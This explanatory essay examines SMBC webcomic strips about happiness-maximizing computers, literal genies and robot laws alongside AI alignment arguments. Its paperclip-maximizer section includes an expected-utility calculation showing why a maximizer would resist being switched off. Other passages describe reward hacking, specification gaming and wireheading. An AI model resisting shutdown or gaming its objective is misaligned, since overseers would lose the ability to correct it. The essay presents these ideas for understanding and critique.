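# Zach Weinersmith's SMBC comics on utility maximizers and literal-minded AI

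## Weinersmith, SMBC and the idea of a maximizing machine

Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal (SMBC) is a daily webcomic by the American cartoonist Zach Weinersmith, running since 2002. It often covers science, philosophy, religion and economics. In some of its strips, a computer, robot or genie does what it was told, with disastrous or absurd results. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, worry about the same pattern.

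Such a disaster could have three explanations: the goal was bad, the goal was fine but badly worded, or the machine understood the request and did something else. Each calls for a different remedy, so it matters which one a given strip depicts.

### The cartoonist and the format

Weinersmith, born Zachary Weiner in 1982, started SMBC in college as a three-panel strip about students. In September 2002 he replaced the continuing story with stand-alone gags, and the comic has had few recurring characters since. He took an English degree, worked in the film industry for about two years, and then returned to university to study physics, which he credits with making the comic geekier. By 2007 he was making a living from the comic. He has written two popular science books, *Soonish* (2017) and *A City on Mars* (2023), with his wife Kelly Weinersmith, a parasite researcher.

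Weinersmith did not finish his physics degree. Symmetry's 2014 profile *Jokes for nerds* says he completed "almost half" of it, and he attributes the comic's learning to reading. According to The Austin Chronicle's *Texas Book Festival 2017* (2017), he reads three to five books a week "when I'm being good", and when he is stuck for an idea he picks up something he finds hard to understand.

By October 2015 the SMBC archive held more than 3,000 strips, which AIPT's *Science Cartoonist Series* (2015) described as ranging from traditional three-panel comics to experimental layouts. Strips also come with hovertext, a line that appears when the cursor rests on the comic, and a bonus panel behind a red button. Fans call the bonus panel the "votey", and the RationalWiki entry *SMBC* dates it to about 2008. Either extra can carry a second punchline. The hovertext of Weinersmith's *Prompt* (2026),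 the strip of 2 August, reads "Hope you like malicious compliance!" Malicious compliance means obeying the letter of an order to spite whoever gave it.

Threats from AI, computers and robots "constantly recur" in the comic, often in an absurdist mode, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Weinersmith, Zach*. The short gag suits these threats because one panel can state a reasonable goal and the next can show the result, leaving the reader to work out the connection. The result serves as a counterexample, since a single plainly horrible outcome that satisfies the goal is enough to show that the goal left something out.

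The gap also lets a cartoonist avoid explaining how the machine got its power or why nobody unplugged it, and a counterexample doesn't show how likely the horrible outcome is. An essayist who wants to persuade readers that the danger is real has to supply those steps.

### Utility functions and maximizers

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that an agent can rank outcomes. A maximizer is an agent that picks whichever action yields the most of one quantity and treats no amount as enough.

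Suppose a car's route planner has a utility function equal to minus the number of minutes the trip takes. The main road takes 31 minutes and scores −31. A side street past a school, at the hour when the children come out, takes 30 minutes and scores −30. The planner picks the side street because its utility function counts only minutes, not the risk to the children. A human driver would probably consider both routes quick enough and take the main road, but a maximizer has no threshold at which a route is quick enough.

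Most actions have uncertain results, so the theory uses an average. For each action *a*, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the products:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

EU stands for expected utility, and the maximizer takes the action with the highest EU. The formula doesn't restrict what utility (U) measures, so it could be minutes, money, happy people (as in a 2012 SMBC strip) or paperclips.

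### The paperclip maximizer

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which destroys humanity as a side effect. Two reference pages tell much the same story about it but credit different people with the idea. The older page, LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, attributes the first description to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its successor, Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, attributes the first mention to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, in a post to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists.

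The AI starts with roughly human ability and a utility function that counts the paperclips in its collection. It might gather paperclips, earn money to buy more, or start to manufacture them. It would then realize that a more intelligent agent makes more paperclips, and would work on its own intelligence for that reason alone. Each improvement makes the next one easier, in a runaway process called an intelligence explosion. Once its abilities are far above the human level, the AI finds better and better techniques, until it is turning first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. Alignment Forum adds that this could happen without an intelligence explosion, since a much less capable system might take over a heavily automated society by some narrow trick.

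The orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can combine high intelligence with almost any goal, is a reply to the objection that anything so intelligent would see that paperclips are a stupid thing to want. Intelligence here means skill at reaching goals, and an agent can have any amount of it without caring about life, love or variety. The AI could rewrite its goal, but it would leave the goal alone because it would judge the change by its current goal, and an AI that stopped wanting paperclips would make fewer of them.

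The thesis is a claim about what is possible, and it does not by itself make a paperclip maximizer likely. To argue that one is likely, its proponents add that human values came from one particular evolutionary history and that nothing would push an arbitrary machine towards them. They have become more careful about this claim. LessWrong Wiki says flatly that human values "don't spontaneously emerge" from a generic optimization process, while the later page says they "seem unlikely to" and adds in a footnote that some form of moral realism (the view that there are moral facts to discover) might hold in practice.

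Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, because matter, energy and continued operation are useful for nearly everything. The choice of paperclips therefore hardly matters. Suppose that the AI will have made one million paperclips if it lets its owners switch it off tonight. If it resists, it has one chance in a hundred of staying on and making a billion, and otherwise it ends up with the same million. Even with no fear of death, it has reason to resist, because the expected utility of resisting is 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000,000, or 10,990,000 paperclips, about eleven times what it gets by giving in.

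The argument is the same for a machine that maximizes cured patients instead of paperclips. There are exceptions, such as a machine whose highest-scoring outcome is being off, but they are rare enough that the argument applies to almost any goal.

Humanity's destruction is then a by-product. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, adding that people are made of atoms it has other uses for. He has since compared this to people building a skyscraper on an ant heap with no wish to kill the ants. The computer scientist Cal Newport, a critic of Yudkowsky's argument, quotes the comparison in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* and finds "sloppy thinking or hyperbole" in the interview it comes from. The comparison does assume that somebody will build a machine as far above people as people are above ants, which is the point most in dispute.

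Variants of the story use goals that sound better. An AI told to eliminate cancer could succeed by vaporizing every human. One told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might turn all available matter into computers to work on it. One that measures happiness by counting smiles might force every human face into a smile, or fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. These read very much like SMBC strips, and in each, whoever chose the goal seems to be at fault.

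Yudkowsky has since said that he meant the paperclip story to illustrate an inner alignment failure, in which the designers aim at one goal and the AI's internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary from outside. Many people instead took it to be about a factory owner who asks for paperclips and gets too many, which would be an outer alignment failure, meaning a failure to give the AI the right goal. The newer name therefore refers to an AI that makes tiny molecular squiggles, which nobody requested.

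A comic about a bad instruction has to show the instruction for the joke to work, so it suits the popular version of the story. The version Yudkowsky says he meant is much harder to draw, because the squiggles don't come from any request a character could have made.

Specification gaming means scoring well on a stated objective without doing what the person who wrote it intended. When the objective is a training reward or a test score, researchers call it reward hacking. It can happen without superintelligence or a disaster, and there is evidence of it in AI systems in use today.

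### Alignment readers meet the comic

People who knew these arguments were reading SMBC early. On LessWrong, a discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, a member called dclayh posted a link to that day's strip under the title *Comic about the Singularity*. The singularity is the supposed point at which self-improving AI changes the world beyond prediction. The post was up by 18 January 2010, when a comment elsewhere on the site linked to it. dclayh called SMBC "a very funny webcomic" and added that its author clearly hadn't read the proper Yudkowsky essays on life after the singularity. The replies were mostly about whether a link to a cartoon deserved its own post and which other webcomics were good, though one reader found the strip insightful, "half unintentionally".

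LessWrong members continued to enjoy the comics and correct them. In October 2010 one member, concerned with public relations, opened *The Singularity in the Zeitgeist*, a thread for tracking how popular culture presented the site's concerns. The first person to reply began by saying that there were too many SMBC comics to fit in one post. Readers went on to list more than thirty by number, with verdicts. They criticized some for repeating "standard free-will confusion", and one for mocking the idea that medical expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules to a patient's case) could work.

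They did not always interpret the strips the same way. The list describes strip #2286 as "an almost-Friendly optimization process", where "Friendly" is Yudkowsky's term for an AI that shares human values. Another thread, *SMBC: dystopian objective function*, presents the same strip as a picture of the horror of having one's values modified arbitrarily, though it also notes that the people in the comic consent at every step.

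A later exchange in the *Zeitgeist* thread came closer to the paperclip argument. One reader said that the previous day's SMBC treated fears of unfriendly AI, the kind associated with Yudkowsky's research institute, as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Another called that "quite a stretch". The first conceded that the comic seemed to assume malevolence where indifference was more likely, but said it was still about a self-improving intelligence that destroys humanity. This is a large concession, because without indifference the machine is just the ordinary killer robot of films, which the paperclip story was meant to replace.

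Strip #2460, "A Short History of Tool Use", shows the self-improvement step of the paperclip argument in four pictures, without a machine. A human applies a wrench to a rock, then a chain of linked wrenches to a tower, then a chain of wrenches to their own head. In the last panel the human is gone and the chain closes into a loop, with tools improving tools. The message behind the red button places Reddit "somewhere between 2 and 3". In the LessWrong thread *SMBC discusses the singularity*, a reader doubted that anybody who did not already know the idea of self-improving AI would understand the comic. That seems right, since the strip alludes to the argument without making it.

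### What Weinersmith has said himself

A character's line is poor evidence of the cartoonist's opinion, since a daily gag comic always needs new premises. Weinersmith's remarks outside the comic are a better guide, and they point away from maximizers.

Most of them date from the publicity for *Soonish* in the autumn of 2017. The book covers ten emerging technologies, including robots, but he told the Texas Book Festival that November that it does not deal specifically with artificial intelligence. The couple had been struck by research on how people behave around robots. In an October interview with The Verge, Kelly Weinersmith described two experiments. In one, a Harvard undergraduate hid nearby and steered a robot up to a dormitory, where it asked residents to let it in. They were about three times as likely to agree when it was carrying cookies, and nobody checked it for a bomb, although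 the university had recently had bomb threats. In the other, at Georgia Tech, students in a building filling with fake smoke followed a robot guide they had reason to think was defective. Some stood beside it waiting for new instructions until an experimenter stepped in.

The conclusion that people are "very trusting of robot overlords" is hers. Zach Weinersmith commented that these were "remote-controlled trash cans", not advanced humanoid machines, and that "movies have got it totally wrong". He made the same point at the festival, where The Austin Chronicle quoted him: "Movies where we're fighting the robots are way too flattering to humans." He then explained to the audience how easily robots could build a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon meant to spread lasting fallout, and kill everyone on Earth.

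The talk was comic, and the bomb is best taken as a joke. Even taken seriously, his remarks are about human gullibility and what robots could do. He doesn't explain why a robot would do it, which is the question the paperclip argument is meant to answer.

Weinersmith discussed existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) in a May 2024 interview about *A City on Mars* with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on the world's most pressing problems. He said that if someone could shift funds around to get humanity through the next century, the share for settling space would be "probably zero". His examples of threats were nuclear war, an asteroid and climate change.

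## The 2012 strip in which a computer maximizes happiness

In SMBC strip #2569, from 2012, a computer must maximize total human happiness, which it calculates by multiplying average happiness by the number of people. It finds a man called Felix, for whom each gain in happiness makes the next one bigger. The total is highest when everyone else serves Felix, so humanity ends up enslaved, building him pyramids. His name is Latin for "happy" or "lucky", a joke that at least two readers missed at first.

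The instruction is clear, the computer follows it faithfully, and Felix really is that happy, so if the result is wrong, the fault lies in the goal. A commenter on the science blog Why Evolution Is True (2015) thought the strip showed how absurd it is to treat increasing happiness as a moral aim. Another said the strip would describe the present economy if money replaced happiness.

### Nozick's utility monster

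Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, whoever gets it. It tends to favour sharing because a meal does more for a hungry person than for a full one, but the theory doesn't guarantee that everyone benefits this way. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets far more wellbeing from each resource than anyone else does, so whatever people give up for it, it gains more than they lose. Nozick wrote that utilitarianism then seems to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

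Nozick meant the utility monster as an objection to utilitarianism. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it a misleading one. He argued that nobody can imagine a life a million times better than that of a very well-off person, so we shouldn't put much weight on our reaction to the case. That reply is weaker if the monster could be a machine. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who prefer the less pejorative term "super-beneficiary", have suggested that digital minds might run faster than human ones, use less energy and have longer and stronger pleasures.

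The LessWrong essay *Humans are utility monsters* argues instead that deferring to a utility monster is "what most people everywhere have always done". Readers of the Felix strip had the same thought about divine kings, whose subjects accepted that luxuries were not for them. This is plausible as history, but it doesn't make the arrangement right, and the essay doesn't go so far as to count the monster in utilitarianism's favour.

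### A hundred units and ten people

The computer is adding up wellbeing. Suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide among Felix and nine other people. Each of the nine gets √x units of wellbeing from x units of resources, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Felix gets x²/10, so each extra unit adds more.

| Arrangement | Total wellbeing | Average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Ten units each | 38.5 | 3.8 |
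| Everything to Felix | 1,000 | 100 |
| Everything to two Felixes, 50 units each, with the nine still alive | 500 | 45.5 |
| Everything to Felix, with the nine dead | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With ten units each, Felix is at 10 and the others are at about 3.16. Moving everything to Felix multiplies the total by 26. (Strictly, the machine does a shade better by leaving the nine about 0.006 units between them, because the first crumb is worth so much to someone with nothing. The total is then 1,000.1.)

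The nine might also work for Felix. Suppose this makes them miserable, at −5 each, or −45 in total. A machine that maximizes total wellbeing will keep them alive only if their labour adds more than 45 to Felix's wellbeing. A machine that maximizes average wellbeing will keep them alive only if their labour adds more than 9,045, because Felix alone gives an average of 1,000 and ten people need a total of 10,000 to match it.

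One LessWrong reader made a similar calculation for the real pyramids. Using rough guesses, he estimated 6.45 billion tourists over about 2,150 years and 6.9 million builders, or about 935 tourists per builder. Another reader objected that many of the builders were probably paid farmers with nothing to do in the dry season.

### Total or average

The LessWrong post that linked to the strip called its computer an average-utility maximizer, and commenters answered that it was maximizing the total. The commenters were right, since the computer maximizes average happiness times population, which is total happiness. The plot also supports their reading, because an average-maximizer would have little reason to want a planet of miserable labourers, who lower the average. The distinction matters only if the computer can change the number of people, because the two goals rank every outcome the same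 way when the population is fixed.

Commenters also disagreed about what each machine would do next. One said that a total-maximizer would clone the monster, or clone everyone else if the monster's gains grew faster than his resources. Another replied that compounding happiness makes it better to give everything to a single Felix, and the table supports this. Cloning would raise the total for a more ordinary monster, whose gains shrink as he gets more. If Felix got 100√x happiness from x units, one Felix with all 100 units would reach 1,000, but two with 50 each would total about 1,414. Cloning everyone else makes sense only to get more workers, each of whom has to add more than 5.

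The first commenter expected the average-maximizer to kill everybody except Felix. Since the deaths might upset Felix, the machine could keep a million people around him and hide what happened to the rest. The commenter said such solutions are easy to think of for anyone who knows how a Soviet factory would exceed its five-year plan.

Maximizing total happiness poses a problem even without a utility monster. Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" is that a big enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a small one whose lives are excellent, because enough small amounts add up to more. In a Weinersmith strip about this, transcribed on SMBC Wiki, one character asks another about the choice between a trillion slightly happy people and a thousand blissed-out ones. The other calls it dumb. He argues that a trillion people would include a thousand Einsteins, if an Einstein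 is one in a billion, and would work out how to manipulate their brains into bliss "about four seconds after they realize they want to". The thousand would have no modern medicine or reliable food supply and would soon suffer a tragedy. He answers "Grow up" when the first character complains that economics in philosophy feels gross.

The strip's character predicts that neither population would stay at the level of happiness Parfit gave it. That's a good joke and a sensible forecast, but it doesn't answer Parfit, who fixed how happy each population is and asked which is better.

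### What the repairs cost

Much of the LessWrong discussion concerned an older puzzle of Yudkowsky's about whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. Somebody who adds up the harm will choose the torture. One commenter argued that the same reasoning must approve of Felix, since in both cases a huge sum outweighs terrible suffering. Others disagreed. One reader worked out that under majority rule, people would torture the man and depose Felix, because most of them gain both times. If they protected whoever is worst off, they would spare the man and still depose Felix. If they maximized the average, they would choose the torture and the pyramids. So a person can accept the torture and reject Felix, but only for a reason other than the size of the sum.

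One commenter wanted to normalize people's utilities, rescaling them so that everybody's worst outcome counts as 0 and best as 1. In the example, all 100 units would take Felix to 1,000 and any of the others to 10, so the machine divides his wellbeing by 1,000 and theirs by 10. Giving Felix everything now scores 1, and an equal split scores about 2.86. The best division scores 3 and gives everything to the other nine, because small amounts barely raise Felix's score. The commenter admitted another oddity. Someone terrified of spiders has a very bad worst outcome, so cake counts for less on their scale, and they would get less of it than someone without that fear who likes cake just as much. He still preferred this to utility monsters. A more sceptical reader had seen no evidence that different people's utilities could be added up, even in theory.

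Capping happiness works in this example. If no one's wellbeing can count for more than 10, Felix reaches the cap with ten units and the equal split becomes the best one. One reader thought happiness naturally worked like this, as a percentage that stops at 100. But somebody has to choose the cap, and any happiness above it counts for nothing. A softer version, in which extra happiness counts for less and less as it approaches a limit, has a similar problem. Another reader noted that it would give up one person's unimaginable happiness to bring someone else an arbitrarily small amount closer to an ordinary level.

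A rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls gives priority to the worst-off person. Under it Felix gets about 5.7 units of resources, less than an equal share, and all ten people end up with a wellbeing of roughly 3.2. But an unhappy person can be a utility monster under this rule. If Felix is replaced by a man who gets only a thousandth of a unit of wellbeing from each unit of resources, that man stays the worst off almost whatever he receives. The machine therefore gives him 99.9 of the 100 units, and everyone ends up with a wellbeing of about 0.1. A commenter at Why Evolution Is True made a looser version of this complaint, that maximizing median or minimum happiness could have its own "race to the bottom".

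The most ambitious fix is to have the machine satisfy people's preferences instead of producing pleasure, so that their wish not to be slaves counts directly, however happy Felix is. One LessWrong reader held that on such a view the happiness in the strip might not be good for Felix either. But if the machine still adds up the strength of preferences, someone with strong enough ones becomes a new Felix. In a discussion of a different strip, *SMBC on human and alien values*, a reader objected to any system that values "things valued by other minds without restraint". A machine could also change what people want. One commenter suggested that it might simply make everyone very happy that the laws of physics keep working.

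### Happiness compared with paperclips

A paperclip maximizer destroys people for the sake of something worthless, but serious philosophers have defended happiness as the only thing good in itself. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, held that the child's game of pushpin was worth as much as poetry if it gave as much pleasure. A committed follower of Bentham could look at Felix's pyramids and conclude that the computer was right.

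The pyramids are a weak point in the strip's picture of a maximizer, because enslaving humanity to build monuments is a slow way to please one man. A LessWrong reader objected that the computer could instead put Felix in a perfect illusion or stimulate the pleasure centres of his brain, which the site's readers call wireheading. Nozick described a similar case in his experience machine thought experiment, in which whoever plugs in gets the best feelings possible. He expected people to feel that real life was still better, which suggests that they want more than pleasure.

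*Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) argues that AI systems trained to maximize a reward will take shortcuts for the same reason a pure pleasure-seeker would plug in. The comparison is useful, but it matters whose pleasure the machine seeks. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* distinguishes an agent that seeks only its own reward, and so may hijack the reward signal, from one whose utility function assigns value to states of the world. Felix's computer seems to be the second kind, so it would have good reason to wire him up but nothing to gain by deceiving itself about his happiness.

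Another SMBC strip takes this idea further. According to the transcript on SMBC Wiki, a "happy face" arrives one autumn and smiles down on humanity's failures. People enjoy seeing it day and night, and when it asks whether it may optimize them for happiness, they agree at once ("Basically any change would improve me!"). It has calculated that the smallest entity that can experience happiness and nothing else needs 429 particles, and it turns the Earth into countless copies of that entity. It starts with the Earth only so that people won't be sad while it reconfigures the sun, the moon and the planets. Then it leaves for Alpha Centauri. Once the whole universe is happy, it will reconfigure itself.

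This computer is a more thorough maximizer than Felix's. It has no use for Felix, or for anyone else who needs a whole body to be happy. Its plan to convert itself at the end also makes sense, because by then its own particles are the only ones not yet happy. In the hovertext, Weinersmith is "ever more in favor of this as a longterm policy".

Bostrom has seriously considered almost the same outcome. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he uses the name hedonium for matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from that arrangement. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) uses the passage against two philosophers who doubted that anybody worried about AI held such a view. If there are objective moral truths, and the true morality requires maximizing pleasure, a superintelligent AI would have strong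 moral reasons to convert everything it could into hedonium, and people would die in the process. Examining its goal closely would not stop it, because it would find the goal correct.

### Smiles as a stand-in for happiness

In both strips the machine increases happiness itself, whereas in a related example it has only outward signs of happiness to work with. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed machines that would learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and would treat human happiness as their basic reward. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine could fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would be better than people at reading expressions and wouldn't mistake a molecule for a happy person.

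The answer misses part of the objection. If the machine's goal is whatever its recognizer scores highly, it can correctly distinguish tiny faces from the faces of real people and still make more of the tiny ones. Hibbard's proposal is safe only if the recognizer gives its highest scores to people who really are happy, including in situations its makers never thought to test.

In Bostrom's version, in *Superintelligence*, an AI with the goal "make us smile" paralyses human facial muscles into permanent beaming smiles. Changing the goal to "make us happy" removes smiling as a stand-in for happiness, but the AI then puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of people's brains, a shortcut that Felix's computer didn't take. A better measure of happiness therefore doesn't help if happiness is too narrow a goal.

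*Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) finds two faults in Bostrom's examples. First, happiness is an ambiguous idea and only a part of wellbeing, and the paper quotes psychologists who say that people need to be "happy for the right reasons". Second, the designers score each possible world as though watching it from a distance, and leave out what they would feel while living in it. Yet the result seems perverse to them because they imagine being one of the people with the frozen smile. In the happy-face strip, only the unhappy people who agree to the plan ever judge it, since their replacements can't experience anything except happiness.

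## Wishes and robot laws obeyed to the letter

In the Felix strip, the instruction was clear but the goal was questionable. Wish stories usually go wrong because somebody asks for something reasonable in words that also allow something awful. Several SMBC genie strips follow this pattern, including one in which the genie is the careless speaker.

### A lawyer, a genie and the word "splork"

The strip of 20 September 2012 puts a lawyer in the story of Aladdin. The genie forbids him to wish for more wishes, but doesn't forbid wishes about vocabulary or about the ban itself. The lawyer first wishes for the made-up word "splork" to be interchangeable with "wish". The ban could still cover the idea of wishing, whatever he calls it, so he next wishes for it to apply only to that idea "paired with the particular word 'wish'". He can now say "I splork for infinite splorks", even though the genie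 meant to rule out that request.

This is specification gaming by a human. The bonus panel alludes to Apple's patent on devices with rounded corners. Techdirt's *When Even Hilarious Web Comic Artists Are Mocking The Insanity* (2012) reposted the strip as a comment on the patent system.

Readers commenting on *I splork for infinite splorks* (2012), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, suggested ways for the genie to avoid granting unlimited wishes. He could hand over infinite splorks but grant only the usual three, because having a wish is different from having it come true. He could also point out that if the two words are interchangeable everywhere, they are interchangeable in the lawyer's second wish, so the ban now covers "splork" too. The lawyer might have exempted "splork" by name, but then he would just be asking the genie to lift the ban, which needs no trick. Another reader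 thought a real lawyer would have asked for that in the first place. A less forgiving reader would make "splork" also mean a small, extremely deadly spider, and let in millions of them.

The genie could also appeal to the spirit of the rule, as contract law allows in some jurisdictions. This reply doesn't depend on a slip in this lawyer's drafting, so it would stop the next lawyer too, provided someone can say what the rule was for.

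In Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), an ordinary genie can't grant "meta-wishes" (wishes about wishes). This tighter rule would block the lawyer's second step. However, TV Tropes, a wiki of storytelling devices, lists characters who wish for more genies, or for a genie who is bad at maths and loses count. Neither is obviously a wish about wishes, so the genie would have to ban each trick separately, after someone had thought of it.

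### Reasonable wishes that go wrong

As TV Tropes describes strip #807, a boy gets a chemistry question wrong by saying that hydrogen has two valence electrons (the outer electrons that form chemical bonds) instead of one. He asks a genie to make it so that he got the question right. The genie changes hydrogen instead of his answer, with dire effects on the world.

Readers of Preposterous Universe, the physicist Sean Carroll's blog, worked out what would happen in a cartoon with the same plot. If every hydrogen atom gained an electron, the universe would fill with highly reactive ions and have a strong negative charge. If the charge of every proton doubled instead, the repulsion would blow matter apart. Another reader remarked that helium already has two electrons, so the genie could have just swapped the elements' names. Any of these changes would make the boy's answer right, as would changing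 what he wrote, and he didn't specify which he wanted.

In the strip of 8 July 2014, the problem is instead the wisher's mistaken belief about his family. A man wishes that his parents were still alive. According to the summary on TV Tropes, the genie revives the couple who actually conceived him, and the father turns out to be the man he knew as his uncle. More careful wording would have helped only if he had known that he needed to clarify "parents".

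In strip #3742, a man wishes to outlive all his enemies. The wish protects him only while he has enemies, so he works to keep them healthy. They grow fond of him and stop being enemies, and his reputation for kindness helps spoil his attempts to make new ones. Eventually he goes mad and jumps off a building. The man undermines the wish himself, without any twisting by the genie, because his efforts to preserve his enemies turn them into friends.

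### The mother in the burning building

People have tried to solve this problem by wording wishes more carefully. One of the splork commenters recommended the Open-Source Wish Project, which set out to write wishes that even a malicious genie couldn't spoil. Yudkowsky thinks the project is futile. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he quotes its wish for immortality, which specifies a rate of healing and a maximum number of days of illness a year.

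His argument uses an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine and resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the user connects it to a coin and chooses heads, the coin will come up heads. The pump can also work by degrees. If heads has a 99% chance of causing a reset and tails has a 1% chance, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads. In general, the final probability of an outcome *o* is proportional to its ordinary probability times its chance of escaping a reset, where *r*(*o*) is the chance that it causes one:

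P′(*o*) ∝ P(*o*) × (1 − *r*(*o*))

The user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their elderly mother is inside. The pump doesn't understand English, but it has scanners, so the user identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, which makes a reset almost certain if the user presses it. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls from the sky and flattens them.

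To see why the explosion happens, suppose that without the pump she stays inside in 900 of 1,001 equally likely outcomes, a firefighter carries her out in 100, and the gas main explodes in one. Suppose also that the rescue is *k* times as likely to escape a reset as her staying inside, and that the explosion, which throws her further, is *k* times as likely to escape one as the rescue.

| *k* | Stays inside | Firefighter carries her out | Explosion throws her out |
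|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 45.0% | 50.0% | 5.0% |
| 30 | 18.75% | 62.5% | 18.75% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 90.8% |

Pushing harder helps her up to a point, but the user has no way of knowing where that point is. The rescue is most likely at *k* = 30, and beyond that the explosion becomes increasingly likely. Distance from the building is a decent stand-in for safety among ordinary futures, but a terrible one among the extreme futures that a strong pump makes likely. Yudkowsky allows for this when he exempts genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent" from his warning.

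The user could forbid explosions, but then the mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. If the user also forbids falls, she might leave the building after the fire, when a rescue worker carries out her body. Yudkowsky argues that people don't have a mental list of forbidden events to copy out. They imagine the explosion, see that she would be dead, and only then object to it. Writing down every objection beforehand would mean judging every possible course of events, which he compares to programming a chess machine by listing a move for every position.

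A Language Log commenter retold a much older version of this from Hindu mythology. The demon king Hiranyakashipu obtains a promise that he will not die indoors or outdoors, by day or by night, on the ground or in the sky, from any weapon, or at the hands of a human or an animal. The god Vishnu takes a form that is part human and part animal, lays the king across his lap on a threshold at twilight, and kills him with his nails.

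It is hard to replace distance with what the user really cares about. The user wants the mother alive, healthy and not traumatized. They would let the family dog die to save her, though they would rather not, and would presumably refuse to sacrifice a neighbour. Yudkowsky also asks whether they would sacrifice a convicted murderer, or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. He concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A genie that shared the wisher's values would be safe, but then the wisher could just tell it to do what they should wish for.

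This is convincing for the pump, which has only the user's input to go on. A firefighter can act safely on "Get my mother out!" because the firefighter already wants most of what the user wants. So a wish can be short if the values behind it come from somewhere else. That fits Yudkowsky's later statement that the essay is about what a machine would have to want, not what it could understand.

### Asimov's laws and a fourth one

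The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov tried a few general rules instead of a long list of exceptions. His Three Laws of Robotics rank a robot's duties. First, it must not injure a human or let one come to harm by doing nothing. Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. Third, it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. According to TV Tropes' *Three Laws-Compliant*, Asimov credited the wording to his editor, John W. Campbell, who said he had only distilled what was already in Asimov's stories.

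Asimov built his plots around the failures of his robot laws, though people sometimes cite them as a serious safety proposal. In "Runaround" (1942), a robot on Mercury has a casual order to fetch selenium and an unusually strong instinct for self-preservation, so it circles the selenium pool at the distance where the two balance. In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot tells people whatever they want to hear because it counts hurt feelings as harm. Asimov also suggested that an unmanned warship could obey the First Law and still kill crews if someone convinced it that all other ships were unmanned too.

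The order of the laws also matters. Randall Munroe's webcomic xkcd shows all six possible orders, and the three that rank obedience above not harming people end in a "Killbot Hellscape". In Terry Pratchett's *Going Postal* (2004), one extra clause lets orders override the ban on harming people. A con man reminds a golem that it mustn't harm a human being, and the golem adds, "Unless Ordered To Do So By Duly Constituted Authority" (quoted in SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*).

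SMBC has made fun of robot laws too. Readers of one such strip joked about a fourth law, against being a dick. One of them wrote a mock bulletin in which many robots named Richard shut down at once and the directive was hurriedly reworded. Others wondered what a robot would do in the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will kill people whichever track it takes. One reader thought that any choice would break the First Law. Another argued that the robot should pull the lever whichever way it was set, because then it would at least not have let anyone come to harm "through inaction".

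The joke about Richard works because it applies dictionary definitions to a phrase everybody understands. A vague rule such as "be decent" covers tricks its author never imagined, provided the reader understands it. A genie with such a rule could send the lawyer away without having to find the flaw in his second wish.

With a vague rule, however, honest people can't tell in advance what is allowed. A farmer who wishes for a good harvest every year is arguably asking for dozens of wishes, and the genie could call that greedy or not, as he pleased. A vague rule is also hard to test. An engineer can count how often a robot pushes people over, but can't count indecent acts without first settling what decency requires. SSEC's *Asimov's Laws in 1942*, a slide from a talk at the University of Wisconsin, makes the general point that laws are inevitably ambiguous and need judges, and warns against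 building "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Vagueness removes some loopholes, but it leaves much more to the judge, who is the robot itself if it applies its own rule.

### Malice and indifference

Many genies in stories want the wish to go wrong. TV Tropes' *Jackass Genie* distinguishes a genie who grants a wish exactly as worded from one who looks for the most nightmarish reading. The literal kind is very old. In Greek myth, Tithonus receives immortality without youth, so he grows older for ever. All The Tropes' *Literal Genie* suggests careful, explicit wording as the remedy for literal genies.

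A malicious genie will use any gap in the wording of a wish, but a maximizer needs no malice, and with one a gap matters only if something bad would score higher. Suppose the user asks only that the mother's heart still be beating tomorrow. A malicious genie would leave her alive but horribly burned. Burns wouldn't raise the pump's score, and they would put her heart at risk, so the pump would probably deliver her in fairly good condition.

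Often something bad does score higher. The beam crushes the user because a future in which the user presses the Regret Button scores terribly, not out of spite. For the same kind of reason, the paperclip maximizer resists when its owners try to switch it off.

Malice would be easier to deal with in one respect, because a malicious wish-granter that has to obey can be told not to play tricks. In the webcomic *Wigu Adventures*, a boy whose magic orb has refused him a hundred wishes cleverly asks it to give him what he asks for and not try to trick him. The same request would have no effect on the Outcome Pump, which isn't trying to trick anybody.

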